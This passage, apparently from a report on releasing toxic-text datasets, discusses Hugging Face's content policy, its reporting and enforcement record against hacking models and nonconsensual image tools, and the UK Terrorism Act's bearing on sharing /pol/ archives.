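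ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, reproduces the policy's wording as of May 2026 in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Restricted content may include material "promoting discrimination or hate speech", terrorist content, and private information such as someone's home address. A dataset can contain hate speech without promoting it, so the policy can be read as allowing HateCheck. It is less clear how the policy applies to Exulan's files, which come with a warning but are meant for training a model on unfiltered posts. If staff read the privacy rule literally, it could also cover Paloma, because AI2 never checked the forum posts for addresses.

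Another clause lets Hugging Face act against material outside the list, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria for this. The company can remove content or close accounts. In ConductAtlas's August 2026 copy, the policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others use their content to generate "pro-terror material", a requirement that seems aimed at Australian users. A milder measure is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to help visitors avoid violent and sexual content.

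According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, but the report opens a public discussion. Reporting publicly is risky for people targeted by a hateful dataset. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after she publicly criticised GPT-4chan. Reports of comments go to the company's moderators instead, and there is a good case for offering the same option for datasets of abuse.

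### How well platforms enforce their rules

The recent evidence on enforcement comes from hacking tools and sexual images, so it is only indirect evidence about toxic text. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. In October 2026 it removed a model that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still offered several other models without safeguards, and that other users advertised their models for attacks. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the rest.

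Enforcement against image tools has also been patchy. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that Spaces, the browser demos that Hugging Face hosts, have almost no safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) then asked the company how many tools for making intimate images without consent it had identified, and how many it had removed.

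Files removed from one website often reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another model-sharing site, had banned them. Copies of GPT-4chan spread in the same way. A takedown can still help, because casual users then have to search for a copy instead of downloading it from a well-known page. But it can't undo a release, so a team that is unsure about a dataset should start with reviewed access, which it can relax later.

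### Where the law changes the choice

For most hate speech, researchers choose between these options on ethical and practical grounds. The law matters more when a collection includes material that could help someone carry out an attack. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and a 2019 amendment added academic research and journalism as explicit examples.

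An ordinary racist post gives no practical help to a terrorist, so section 58 wouldn't normally apply to it. A full forum archive is riskier because it may contain the manifestos of mass shooters, which can include details of weapons or tactics. Voué and colleagues describe how /pol/ users spread and idolised these documents. A university team that studies the archive can point to the research defence, but a hobbyist who downloads it to train a chatbot would have to argue for another reasonable excuse.

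The defence covers a researcher's own collection and possession. Passing on a terrorist publication can be a separate offence under the Terrorism Act 2006, so having users sign a promise of good behaviour may not be enough. A British team that wants to share a /pol/ archive should first search it for manuals and manifestos, remove them from the general release, and take legal advice before sharing them even with approved researchers.
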